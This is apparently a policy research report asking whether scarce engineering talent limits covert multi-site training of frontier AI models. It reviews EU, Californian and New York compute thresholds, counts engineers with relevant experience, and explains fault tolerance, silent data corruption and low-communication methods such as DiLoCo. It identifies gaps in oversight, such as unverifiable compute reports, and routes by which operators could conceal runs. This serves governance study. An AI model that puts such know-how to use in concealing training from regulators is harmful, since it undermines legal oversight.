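# Engineering talent as a limit on covert large-scale distributed training

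## Multi-site training, oversight thresholds and what a binding constraint is

Covert large-scale distributed training means training a large AI model across several separate sites while concealing the run from an authority entitled to know about it. This worries regulators because several laws on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) impose duties based on the size of a training run, and developers have mostly trained these models in single, enormous data centres that are hard to overlook. An operator that could spread the work over many smaller buildings would be harder to notice. One counterargument is that hardly anyone could do this, because few engineers can keep such a run going, they learned how by doing it, and a secret project would struggle to hire them. The strength of that argument depends on what the work involves, who attempts it and what else they lack.

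### How a training run works, and why the chips sit together

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. In pretraining, the first and most compute-heavy stage of training, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the prediction slightly, make the adjustments and move on to the next batch. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. European law uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to complete a run of that size, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

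Data parallelism is a standard way to divide the work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it on its own share of the data. Because the data differ, the replicas' weights would also come to differ. To prevent this, the groups exchange and average their changes after every step, so that all replicas start the next step with identical weights.

For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that exchange involves about 200 gigabytes of changes per step, which would take almost half an hour to send once over a one-gigabit line. Inside a data centre, the chips update one another several times a second. Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that each connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light travels through fibre-optic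 cable at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Developers therefore put the chips in a single building and connect them with purpose-made cables.

Limits on electricity supply, however, favor splitting training across sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one site, but several smaller sites can draw on different parts of the grid. Some leading laboratories had already trained models across multiple sites by 2025.

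Low-communication training makes the distance between sites less of a problem. The sites train for many steps between exchanges, exchange less data each time, or both. In DiLoCo, the best-known family of such methods, copies of the model train locally and a second optimizer merges their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that these methods often cut the intensity of synchronization by as much as a factor of 500. In the example above, half an hour of transfer spread over 500 steps adds about three seconds per step, which might be tolerable. When the startup Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, the machines synchronized once every 38 minutes.

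These methods make training less efficient, because replicas drift apart when they rarely synchronise, and merging them loses some of what each has learned. Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly how much efficiency is lost, though Transformer took the companies' continued demand for giant data centres as a sign that the loss is substantial. The operator also still needs roughly the same number of chips, or somewhat more, but can spread them across several sites.

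### Multi-site and decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralized training, partly because writers on AI policy often use the terms interchangeably. They define distributed training as training across physically distant pools of compute under one central entity. Multi-site training is a clearer name, since every large run is "distributed" over many chips in the older engineering sense. Decentralized training, in their usage, runs on machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for one party using many sites and INTELLECT-1 for many parties in many places. They add that, as of mid-2025, no project was fully decentralized, because some organization still ran a server or told the machines what to do. This section therefore uses a looser definition, in which decentralized training means training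 one model on machines that many independent parties contribute over the internet.

A decentralized project recruits strangers, so it has to advertise, and an official could probably join it, but a regulator would have difficulty finding someone to order to stop. A multi-site run has an owner who could be ordered to stop, provided that the authority knows the run exists. A covert run would most naturally be multi-site, because one organization controls the buildings, the staff and what outsiders can learn from them. However, the two arrangements share many techniques, and decentralized projects publish far more about their work than the large companies do, so much of the evidence on how hard the engineering is comes from those projects.

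### What the law asks of a large run

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties. Three laws with such thresholds matter most at the end of 2026, and "covert" means something different under each.

In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, since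 they have to allocate chips in advance. On that reading, which does not bind the courts, a developer can have to notify the Commission before training starts. The rules have applied since August 2025. From 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can enforce them by demanding documents and access to models, and by imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

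A covert run in the European sense is therefore one whose operator plans to sell or supply the model in the Union, foresees that training will pass 10^25 FLOP, and does not tell the Commission. The plan to supply the model matters because a "provider" is someone who places a model on the Union market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research or development before that point. An operator who trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe appears to have no obligations to the Commission.

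The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of such risk from models they use internally. Developers of either size must publish a report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The statute doesn't require anyone to announce a run before it starts. A company with $400 million in revenue could legally train past 10^26 operations without disclosing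 it until release, unless a critical safety incident occurred first. In California, then, a covert run would be one that a large developer left out of its framework and summaries.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to a register. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's threshold and revenue line and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The section published as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current statement on file. The statement names the company, its owners and three contacts but does not describe particular runs, so a developer that has filed can still start one unannounced. Covert training in New York would chiefly mean a large developer working in the state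 without having filed. The penalty for that is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment, which is a small sum for such a company. The Act defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so it does not cover a government's own run.

Oversight by compute threshold depends largely on what developers choose to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed European, American and British policy and found no independent technical means, in any of them, of checking a reported compute figure or confirming that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The European threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. The argument that scarce engineering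 talent limits covert training is stronger for larger runs, so it fits poorly with a threshold that many firms can reach.

Stricter limits exist only as proposals, and Ansari places the international ones at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how governments might check compliance with a treaty that capped the size of training runs. They assumed that violators would be states with ample resources, and expected them to work covertly and spread their runs over many sites. Under such a treaty, almost any concealed run above the cap would count as covert, whoever carried it out and whether or not anyone sold the model.

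### What a binding constraint is

A reporting duty alone will not stop an operator who intends to conceal a training run, but a shortage of chips, money or skill may. A binding constraint is the only resource whose increase alone would let an actor do more.

Take an invented company. Suppose its chips would support a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP if it had unlimited money and perfect engineers. Suppose its money, taken alone in the same way, would stretch to 3 × 10^25, and its engineers could hold together a run of 5 × 10^24 before failures overwhelmed them. The largest feasible run is the smallest of the three:

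largest run = min(chips, money, skill) = min(6 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 5 × 10^24) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Skill is the binding constraint, so doubling the company's chips, or raising more money to buy them, would not make a larger run feasible. If better engineers raised the skill limit to 10^26, the largest feasible run would grow sixfold, to 3 × 10^25, at which point money would become the binding constraint. An export control that halved the company's chips at the outset, while skill was still the limit, would not reduce its largest run.

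In practice, though, these resources are not independent, because a more skilled team needs fewer chips to do the same training. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second, run for 100 days. At full speed they would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, but no run achieves this, because chips wait for data and for each other, and sometimes break. An unskilled team that got 10 percent of the maximum would finish with 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while a good team that got 40 percent would finish with about 3.5 × 10^25, four times as much from the same machines and well past the European threshold.

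Money also buys skill. If the clumsy team's employer gave up a tenth of its chips to pay for the good team, it would still come out 3.6 times ahead. If an extra $10 million would hire the missing engineers and so enlarge the run, the binding constraint is money. Skill is a separate binding constraint only when the actor would pay for more of it but cannot get it in time at any price it can afford.

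The usual reason to think this happens is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a thing or working beside experts, and that written instructions do not fully convey. A paper can list the settings a team used, but it rarely conveys how an engineer decides, when a training curve jumps, whether to wait, restart from yesterday's saved copy or look for a faulty chip. Published knowledge can reach a new team overnight, but tacit knowledge moves with the people who have it or grows slowly through practice, and practice on large runs requires chips.

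### Four kinds of actor, and the talent thesis

The binding constraint differs from one actor to another. Ansari sorts potential violators into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors, but the commercial class is too broad here because it groups companies that own data centres with those that rent compute by the month. This section therefore uses four groups. States can raise very large sums and order people to work on a project. Large companies have revenue near or above the $500 million line, and they have their own chips and experienced staff. Funded startups have investors' money and usually rent their compute. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the most prominent startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025, with the best-funded raising $50 million. Small groups and individuals have whatever they can buy, borrow or rent themselves.

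In its best version, the talent thesis holds that a covert actor with enough chips and money would still fail for lack of skilled engineers, or would have to recruit so many people that one of them talked. The argument is that a multi-site run near the legal thresholds goes wrong in ways no manual covers. Machines drop out, chips of different types fall out of sync, and replicas that rarely synchronize diverge until the model stops improving. Few people can diagnose and repair such failures, and they learned how at the handful of organizations that have done it. Published papers cannot replace these people, and neither, yet, can AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and debugging code with little supervision). Money cannot fix the shortage quickly, and secrecy makes it worse because a covert project cannot advertise jobs or ask outsiders for help.

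Any step in this argument could be wrong. The thesis would be much weaker if a team with no veterans of the leading laboratories completed a multi-site run close to 10^25 FLOP, working mainly from published material. It would be just as weak if AI agents could take over the diagnosis and repair, or if a run needed so few experts that a secret project could find them among people it already trusted.

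Engineering talent may also not be the binding constraint, because a shortage of chips may already exclude everyone who lacks the engineers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to deliver the compute for a frontier model, even counting several sites together. It is hard to tell which shortage matters, because mostly the same companies have the chips and the engineers, so either could explain why so few have succeeded. The two explanations could be tested on a newcomer with plenty of chips and an inexperienced team, or on a skilled team with little hardware.

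## Who has run large multi-site training, and how many people that is

Startups have trained fairly small models across separate sites over the ordinary internet, and large companies have trained much bigger ones across their own data centres. Any count of the people with this experience is reasonably firm for the small runs but mostly guesswork for the large ones, because those companies publish little.

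### The public runs

The table below gives the best-known cases in order of date. Where a developer gives no compute figure, a rule of thumb supplies one. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives

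6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

| Run | Organization | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Sites or contributors | Named authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | December 2023 | – | – | about 2 × 10^25 | several sites, with several clusters at each | not counted |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 suppliers; five countries | 12 |
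| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | – | – | – | several sites | not counted |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved participants only | – |
| 8B Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 2025 | 8 billion | – | between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | begun September 2025 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at least 70 contributors, about 17 at a time | 9 |
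| Decoupled DiLoCo | Google | April 2026 | 12 billion | – | – | four US regions | 10 core, 2 operations, 12 advisers |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run by Prime Intellect on machines lent by 30 independent suppliers, who could join or leave during training. At its peak, the run used 14 machines on three continents, with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing in that arrangement, and 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States. Five of the report's 12 authors worked at other companies (Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Together AI), so even this small project drew on skill from outside the firm that ran it.

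Covenant AI then trained a model seven times as large, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and that a scoring system running on a blockchain selected which contributions to use and reward. An average of 16.9 contributors, out of a maximum of 20, fed into each update, so a typical update drew on at least 135 chips. The token total is approximate because contributors send back only their changes to the model, and the company has to infer how much text they processed, according to its progress report *Checkpoint-One*. Two of the paper's nine authors belong to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and most of the others to Covenant AI.

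Covenant-72B performed respectably. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-70B in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. However, Meta's model dates from 2023, and it did better on several other tests. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute at which the European duties begin.

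Training a model on a trillion tokens doesn't prove that a team has mastered the work, however. Lidin and colleagues ran the same test on a checkpoint (a saved copy) of Nous Research's Consilience 40B, which had trained on slightly more text than Covenant-72B. It scored 24.2 percent, while guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent. The project was still under way, so the score doesn't measure a finished model, but anyone counting the people who have done this work has to decide whether to include such a run. The count below includes the Nous researchers behind the method.

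Pluralis instead divided the model itself among the machines, so that no single machine had to hold all of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) places the Pluralis model, Consilience and INTELLECT-1 in the range from 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Pluralis has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

Among the companies, Google has the longest public record. Lockwood, in notes on training across clusters, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, saying Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Epoch AI puts the largest version of Gemini 1.0 among models trained with around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is about right, Google had trained a model across sites using twice the compute of the AI Act's threshold before the Act became law.

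The companies' sites are often close together and well connected, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, described three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Google was upgrading the area's sites with fast fibre, and SemiAnalysis expected the four to form a single training cluster by 2026. An engineer who has linked campuses like these knows a lot about very large runs, but may never have had to keep one running over a slow, unreliable connection. How OpenAI connected its sites for GPT-4.5 is not public.

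Google has run the company project most like the startups' work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Data centres can get roughly that bandwidth from existing internet connections, without new cables between them. The run demonstrates the technique, but the model is small by Google's standards, so it doesn't show that Google has used the technique for a leading model.

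Some of the best-documented large projects from the second half of 2026 used a conventional layout, though Core Automation's run, covered in the next section, spanned two sites. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. Only 23 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, which reduces the compute needed. A Chinese news article, *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (Huxiu, 2026), gave the planned total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems, or 792 chips at 72 per system. The planned compute is more than five times that of Covenant-72B.

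Marin's team was small, having grown from one full-time employee to ten in the year before the launch, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall described it as going "almost boringly well". Later in November, Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, described scaling up the pretraining of a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe, which people had previously thought infeasible. Experience with large runs is clearly spreading beyond the big companies, but experience with large multi-site runs is harder to find.

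### Counting the people

The talent thesis depends mostly on how many people have trained models close to the frontier and have also trained across multiple sites. Many more people have done only one of these, so it helps to estimate each group separately.

The easiest people to count are those named in published work on training across sites. Twelve publications cover much of this work: the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, Google's announcement of Decoupled DiLoCo, and nine research papers that Lidin and colleagues cite, on the methods behind these runs and on a 2021 volunteer project. Together they list 115 names, including the advisers and operations staff whom Google thanked.

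Many of the names recur. Google's four publications have 55 names but only 35 different people, and Arthur Douillard appears on all four. Covenant AI and its academic partners have 29 names on five publications, belonging to 15 people, and Eugene Belilovsky of Mila is on every one. The remaining three publications add 31 names and 30 people, since Max Ryabinin worked on both INTELLECT-1 and the 2021 project. That leaves

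35 + 15 + 30 = 80 people

This field is small. Five of the seven people Epoch AI thanked for comments on its survey of the field are among the 80.

A stricter count would include only the 12 people who wrote the INTELLECT-1 report, the 9 who wrote the Covenant-72B report, and the 10 leads and core contributors to Decoupled DiLoCo. That gives 31 people, with no overlaps.

The companies' unpublished work is the main unknown. If only Google and OpenAI have trained leading models across sites, and ten people at each did the essential work, as many as in Decoupled DiLoCo's core team, the low figure is 20. Heim and Pilz put the number of companies with enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model at about a dozen. If all of them have trained one across sites, with a hundred engineers each, the high figure is 1,200. The hundred comes from Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks,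 who told the venture capital firm a16z that ordinary businesses would not have the hundred-person infrastructure teams of a large laboratory.

The high estimate of people with cross-site experience should also include those who supplied machines to the decentralized runs. INTELLECT-1 had 30 suppliers and Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, which adds about 100 people. Most of them ran one or a few machines under someone else's direction and probably learned little about managing a whole run.

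Too many people have pretrained at scale in one cluster to count by name, so this estimate multiplies the number of organizations by team size. "At scale" here means 10^24 FLOP or more, which Marin's run exceeded. Bertuzzi forecasts tens of models above 10^25 FLOP, and some organizations train several, so 20 to 50 organizations is a plausible range. Marin, with ten employees, is an example of a small team. For a large one, the Chinese company Moonshot AI credited 168 people on the paper for its model Kimi K2.

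| Experience | Low | High | How the figures arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at scale in one cluster | 200 | 8,400 | 20 organizations × 10 people; 50 organizations × 168 people |
| Training across sites, at any scale | about 50 | about 1,400 | 31 named people + 20 at companies; 80 named people + 100 suppliers + 1,200 at companies |
| Both, near the frontier | 20 | 1,200 | 2 companies × 10 people; 12 companies × 100 people |

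The last row matters most for the thesis, and it spans a factor of 60. A few hundred people seems the most reasonable estimate. Probably not all of the dozen companies have trained a leading model across sites, and not everyone on a large infrastructure team works on a given run. But ten people is very few to keep a run of more than 10^25 FLOP going around the clock for months.

A few people with experience of both settings below the frontier can be identified by name. Quentin Anthony, who co-wrote the Covenant-72B report, is also the lead author of Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), which describes pretraining a large model on a conventional cluster using only AMD chips. That paper has 20 authors from Zyphra, IBM and AMD, and Anthony is the only one who is also among the 80.

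### What the insiders' figures count

The best-known guess at the size of the talent pool is that fewer than 1,000 people can build a frontier model. It is usually attributed to Rao, but the number came from a journalist. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked whether Rao would put "the number of researchers who can build a new frontier model under 1,000", and Rao answered "Yeah". Rao gave no method and no lower limit.

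The figure also counts researchers. In the same interview, Rao said that scaling up a model takes infrastructure talent, which "is not AI talent, per se", and that the number of people able to build and manage the infrastructure was growing. In Rao's account, the scarce people were the top researchers whose ideas can change a product. The engineers who keep a run going across several sites mostly do infrastructure work. The figure therefore gives little support to the thesis that nobody could staff a covert run, and Rao's remarks about infrastructure count somewhat against that thesis. An operator who copied a published design would also have less need for the researchers Rao found so hard to hire.

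Rao's remarks in the conversation with a16z are still compatible with the thesis. Rao said that undergraduates from Stanford and Berkeley now understood the standard ways of adapting a language model, "at least conceptually", and that the talent was spreading into many businesses, but that those businesses would lack a large laboratory's density of skilled people. If keeping a large run going takes a hundred specialists in one place, having many people who understand the ideas will not be enough.

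A smaller figure, "a couple hundred" people, is sometimes also attributed to Rao, but it does not appear in the Verge interview. It is easy to confuse with a figure in *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025), where an unnamed industry source estimated that "at least a few hundred" top researchers and engineers had become rich enough to retire. The source was explaining why high salaries no longer attract such people.

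The figure of 1,000 falls within the range for people with both kinds of experience near the frontier. The overlap doesn't confirm either one, because the figure is for researchers who could design a model, while the range covers engineers and others who have worked on certain runs.

### Where the count goes wrong

Author lists are a poor guide to who did what. Half of the 24 people Google credited on Decoupled DiLoCo advised or gave other support, and some may never have worked on the training system. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, names dozens of contributors in random order, so a reader cannot tell who ran the pretraining and who worked on evaluation or the product. The estimate therefore excludes company-wide credits for models such as Gemini.

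Operations staff cause the opposite error because reports often leave them out. Google thanked two people for operational support, and many reports name none, although a long run also depends on technicians who replace failed parts and network engineers who maintain the links between sites. The people who supply hardware to decentralized runs are often impossible to identify. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on Prime Intellect's follow-up project, thanks 18 contributors, mostly by online nicknames. At least one, "jackminong", is very likely Jack Min Ong, who co-wrote the INTELLECT-1 report, so adding suppliers to authors counts some people twice.

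Chinese work is almost certainly undercounted. None of the 12 publications comes from a Chinese company, although the author list of Kimi K2 alone is more than twice as long as the whole list of 80. If even one Chinese laboratory has trained a large model across sites without publishing that it did so, dozens of people could be missing. The count could similarly miss people at American companies that do not describe how they lay out their training runs. The high estimate allows for some of this by assuming that all dozen companies have cross-site teams, but the number of companies and the size of their teams are both guesses.

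The most serious problem is that the list of people who have worked on this training differs from the list of people who could run it. Some of the 80 people probably could not run a large multi-site project, because they contributed a piece of mathematics or gave advice. Many people outside the list could learn. Covenant AI had worked with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters before its first attempt at 72 billion, and Marin had never trained a model as large as its 2026 one. Covenant AI still advertised for engineers with experience of training language models during its run, which suggests that more experience was worth paying for even though the project had started without it.

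The size of the pool also matters less if a project needs only a few people from it. INTELLECT-1 had 12 authors, Covenant-72B had 9, and Marin had 10 full-time employees, though all three also had outside help. A pool of a few hundred people could staff dozens of teams that small. However, all three runs used less than 10^25 FLOP, and neither Google nor OpenAI has published how many people it needed to train across sites above that level.

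## Keeping a run going when machines fail or differ

The number of people a large run needs depends on how often it breaks and how much of the repair can be automated. Large runs break often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other failures.

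This improvement is recent. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips around the end of 2021. Its public logbook shows engineers taking turns on call, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. That is one restart for every 1,700 days of chip time, compared with one significant intervention for every 295,000 in the Llama 3 run. A restart can be quick, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but automation has clearly taken over most of this work. Some of the tools are free. In 2024 the startup Imbue published the scripts it used to test and repair about 4,000 chips before training its 70-billion-parameter model.

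### From a dead chip to a restarted run

In a conventional run, every replica waits for the others' changes before taking the next step, so one failed chip can leave thousands idle. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified the interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips and attributed 78 percent to hardware, most often to the chips' memory.

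Often the first sign of a failure is that the run has stopped. Meta's monitoring software collects records from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds, works out which chips are waiting for which others, and follows the chain back to the one causing the delay. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the software identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases. A spare machine then replaces the faulty one, the chips reconnect, and each loads its part of the latest checkpoint. The run has to repeat any work done since that checkpoint.

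Saving more often reduces the repeated work but spends more time on saving. Suppose a save takes S minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures arrive every F minutes on average. A failure typically lands halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about

S/T + T/(2F)

This is smallest when

T = √(2 × S × F)

At the Llama 3 failure rate, F is about 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run then spends about 5 percent of its time saving and 5 percent repeating work, for a total loss of roughly 10 percent, plus the time each restart takes. If a save takes ten seconds, the loss falls to about 4 percent. The exact interval matters much less. With one-minute saves, an engineer who saved every 30 minutes would still lose only about 11 percent, so choosing the interval takes little skill.

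Failure rates per chip seem to have changed little. The Llama 3 figures imply one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports about 47,000 for the training of Meta's newer Muse Wonder models, and more than 54,000 after repairs to the chips' built-in software. The comparison is inexact because the newer chips are a different type and Meta may have changed how it counts interruptions. During Muse Wonder pretraining, goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, was above 85 percent.

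If each chip fails at a roughly constant rate, the number of failures depends almost entirely on total chip-hours, however many chips share the work. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at 400 trillion operations a second per chip. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the operator should expect about 140 interruptions, whether it uses 1,000 chips for nearly ten months or 10,000 chips for one month. Worn or badly maintained chips would fail more often.

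Restarting the whole run after each failure works poorly at the largest scales. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At around 100,000 chips, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery from each, which leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44 percent of the time, for training. To avoid this, they restarted only the replica containing the broken chip while the others kept training. The returning replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and sends a change of zero for one step. This doesn't affect the total, so all the replicas finish that step with identical weights.

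Meta tested this once, briefly, with 12 replicas in four buildings. It calculated that useful time would rise to 80 percent, assuming that each failure stalls the whole run for 3 minutes and leaves 11 of the 12 replicas working for another 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent

In the test, training stalled for longer, about 3 minutes when the replica failed and 100 seconds when it returned, which would put the share of time spent training at about 72 percent. Meta had since fixed two causes of the delay but had not rerun the test. Both this figure and the earlier one are well above 44 percent. However, an operator with 10,000 chips would not need this method, because conventional restarts still work well at that size. Even on 32,000 chips, Meta's job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

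### Errors that raise no alarm

The failures above stop the run, and software can trace the cause. In silent data corruption, however, a chip calculates a wrong number and reports no error. The wrong number enters that replica's changes to the weights, and averaging then passes it to every other replica. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated such events could affect training every week or two.

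Silent corruption and other numerical errors take much more human time. They caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the server holding those weights and tested it. They later built a tool that repeats the same short piece of training on a server with all randomness switched off. If the results differ between repeats, the server is faulty.

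Xia and colleagues found that the most damaging calculation errors may not cause a big jump in the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts text), so an engineer who watched only the training curve could easily miss them. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and deliberately flipped bits in the results of different calculations. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation, in which the model makes its prediction, caused a large jump in the loss that later training largely undid. Errors in the numbers that set how strongly each word attends to earlier words barely moved the loss at first, but left the model worst off at the end.

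Software can catch some of these errors. Xia and colleagues' method does the most sensitive calculation twice and compares the answers, which slowed training by 2 to 7 percent on models of up to about a billion parameters. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao's method (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026) looks for suspicious changes to the weights and redoes the latest step when it finds one. They tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Both teams used small models and artificial errors, so it is unclear how well their methods would work on a model hundreds of times larger, with chips that fail in unexpected ways.

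Software bugs can be just as hard to find, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4.5. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded conversation that OpenAI released in April 2025, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the company used several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI had to change how its software tracked the state of the run and combine many separate pieces of work in a short time. It did several large trial runs first, but the real run still began far more slowly than planned. The estimated time to finish was initially about two years and fell as engineers fixed problems during training.

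One crash occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps, so a busy team could easily have ignored it. Engineers were also investigating several faults with different symptoms, which they assumed had different causes. They voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software library that most AI developers use. OpenAI had written its own code for the important calculations and used PyTorch's for minor ones. With certain rare patterns of data, the function tried to use the wrong part of the chip's memory. Correcting the function fixed all the faults.

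The story partly supports the talent thesis. No monitoring tool connected the symptoms, and the team succeeded because it kept investigating a fault it could have lived with. The staff also said that about half of the things that looked alarming during training turned out to be harmless, so knowing when to stop a run is itself a skill. But the bug had little to do with using several clusters, and it was in public software. Once someone fixes a bug like that in the public version, later teams don't encounter it or need the experience of the people who found it.

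Tootoonchian thought GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could handle. The next tenfold increase in scale would need better fault tolerance, so that staff would not have to keep such a huge run going by hand.

### What separate sites add

Splitting a run between sites adds a slower link, so engineers have to choose what to send across it. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advise keeping tensor parallelism, which divides each layer of a model among chips, inside one machine, because the chips have to exchange results within every layer. Data parallelism needs far fewer exchanges. Salpekar and colleagues applied the same logic at Meta, where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. They kept each replica of the model in a single building and sent only the replicas' combined changes between buildings.

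With a good enough network link, conventional training can work over long distances. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips at two sites roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it got from a single site. The company sells both the chips and the networking, so it had a strong incentive to choose favorable conditions. But the result suggests that an operator with a fast private line could avoid most of the newer methods and most of the skill they require.

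Training over an ordinary internet connection is much harder, and low-communication training solves only part of the problem. In the original DiLoCo, the sites still have to wait for each other at every exchange. If seven sites finish their steps in 38 minutes and the eighth takes 50, the seven sit idle for 12 minutes. If the eighth site loses power, the others wait until somebody removes it from the run.

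*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own replica of the model, and connects them to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The system splits the model's weights into 24 fragments. At each step the learners send one fragment to the syncer, so each fragment is up to 24 steps old when its turn comes. The syncer needs the fragment from only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most tests, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. It then uses an outer optimizer to merge what it has received and sends back the result while the learners continue training.

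The merge has to allow for learners that have done different amounts of work. The weight each one gets is

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

where both counts start again after each update. A learner that has lost half its chips might process half as many tokens in the same number of steps, and would then have a quarter of the usual influence. One that has dropped out counts for nothing.

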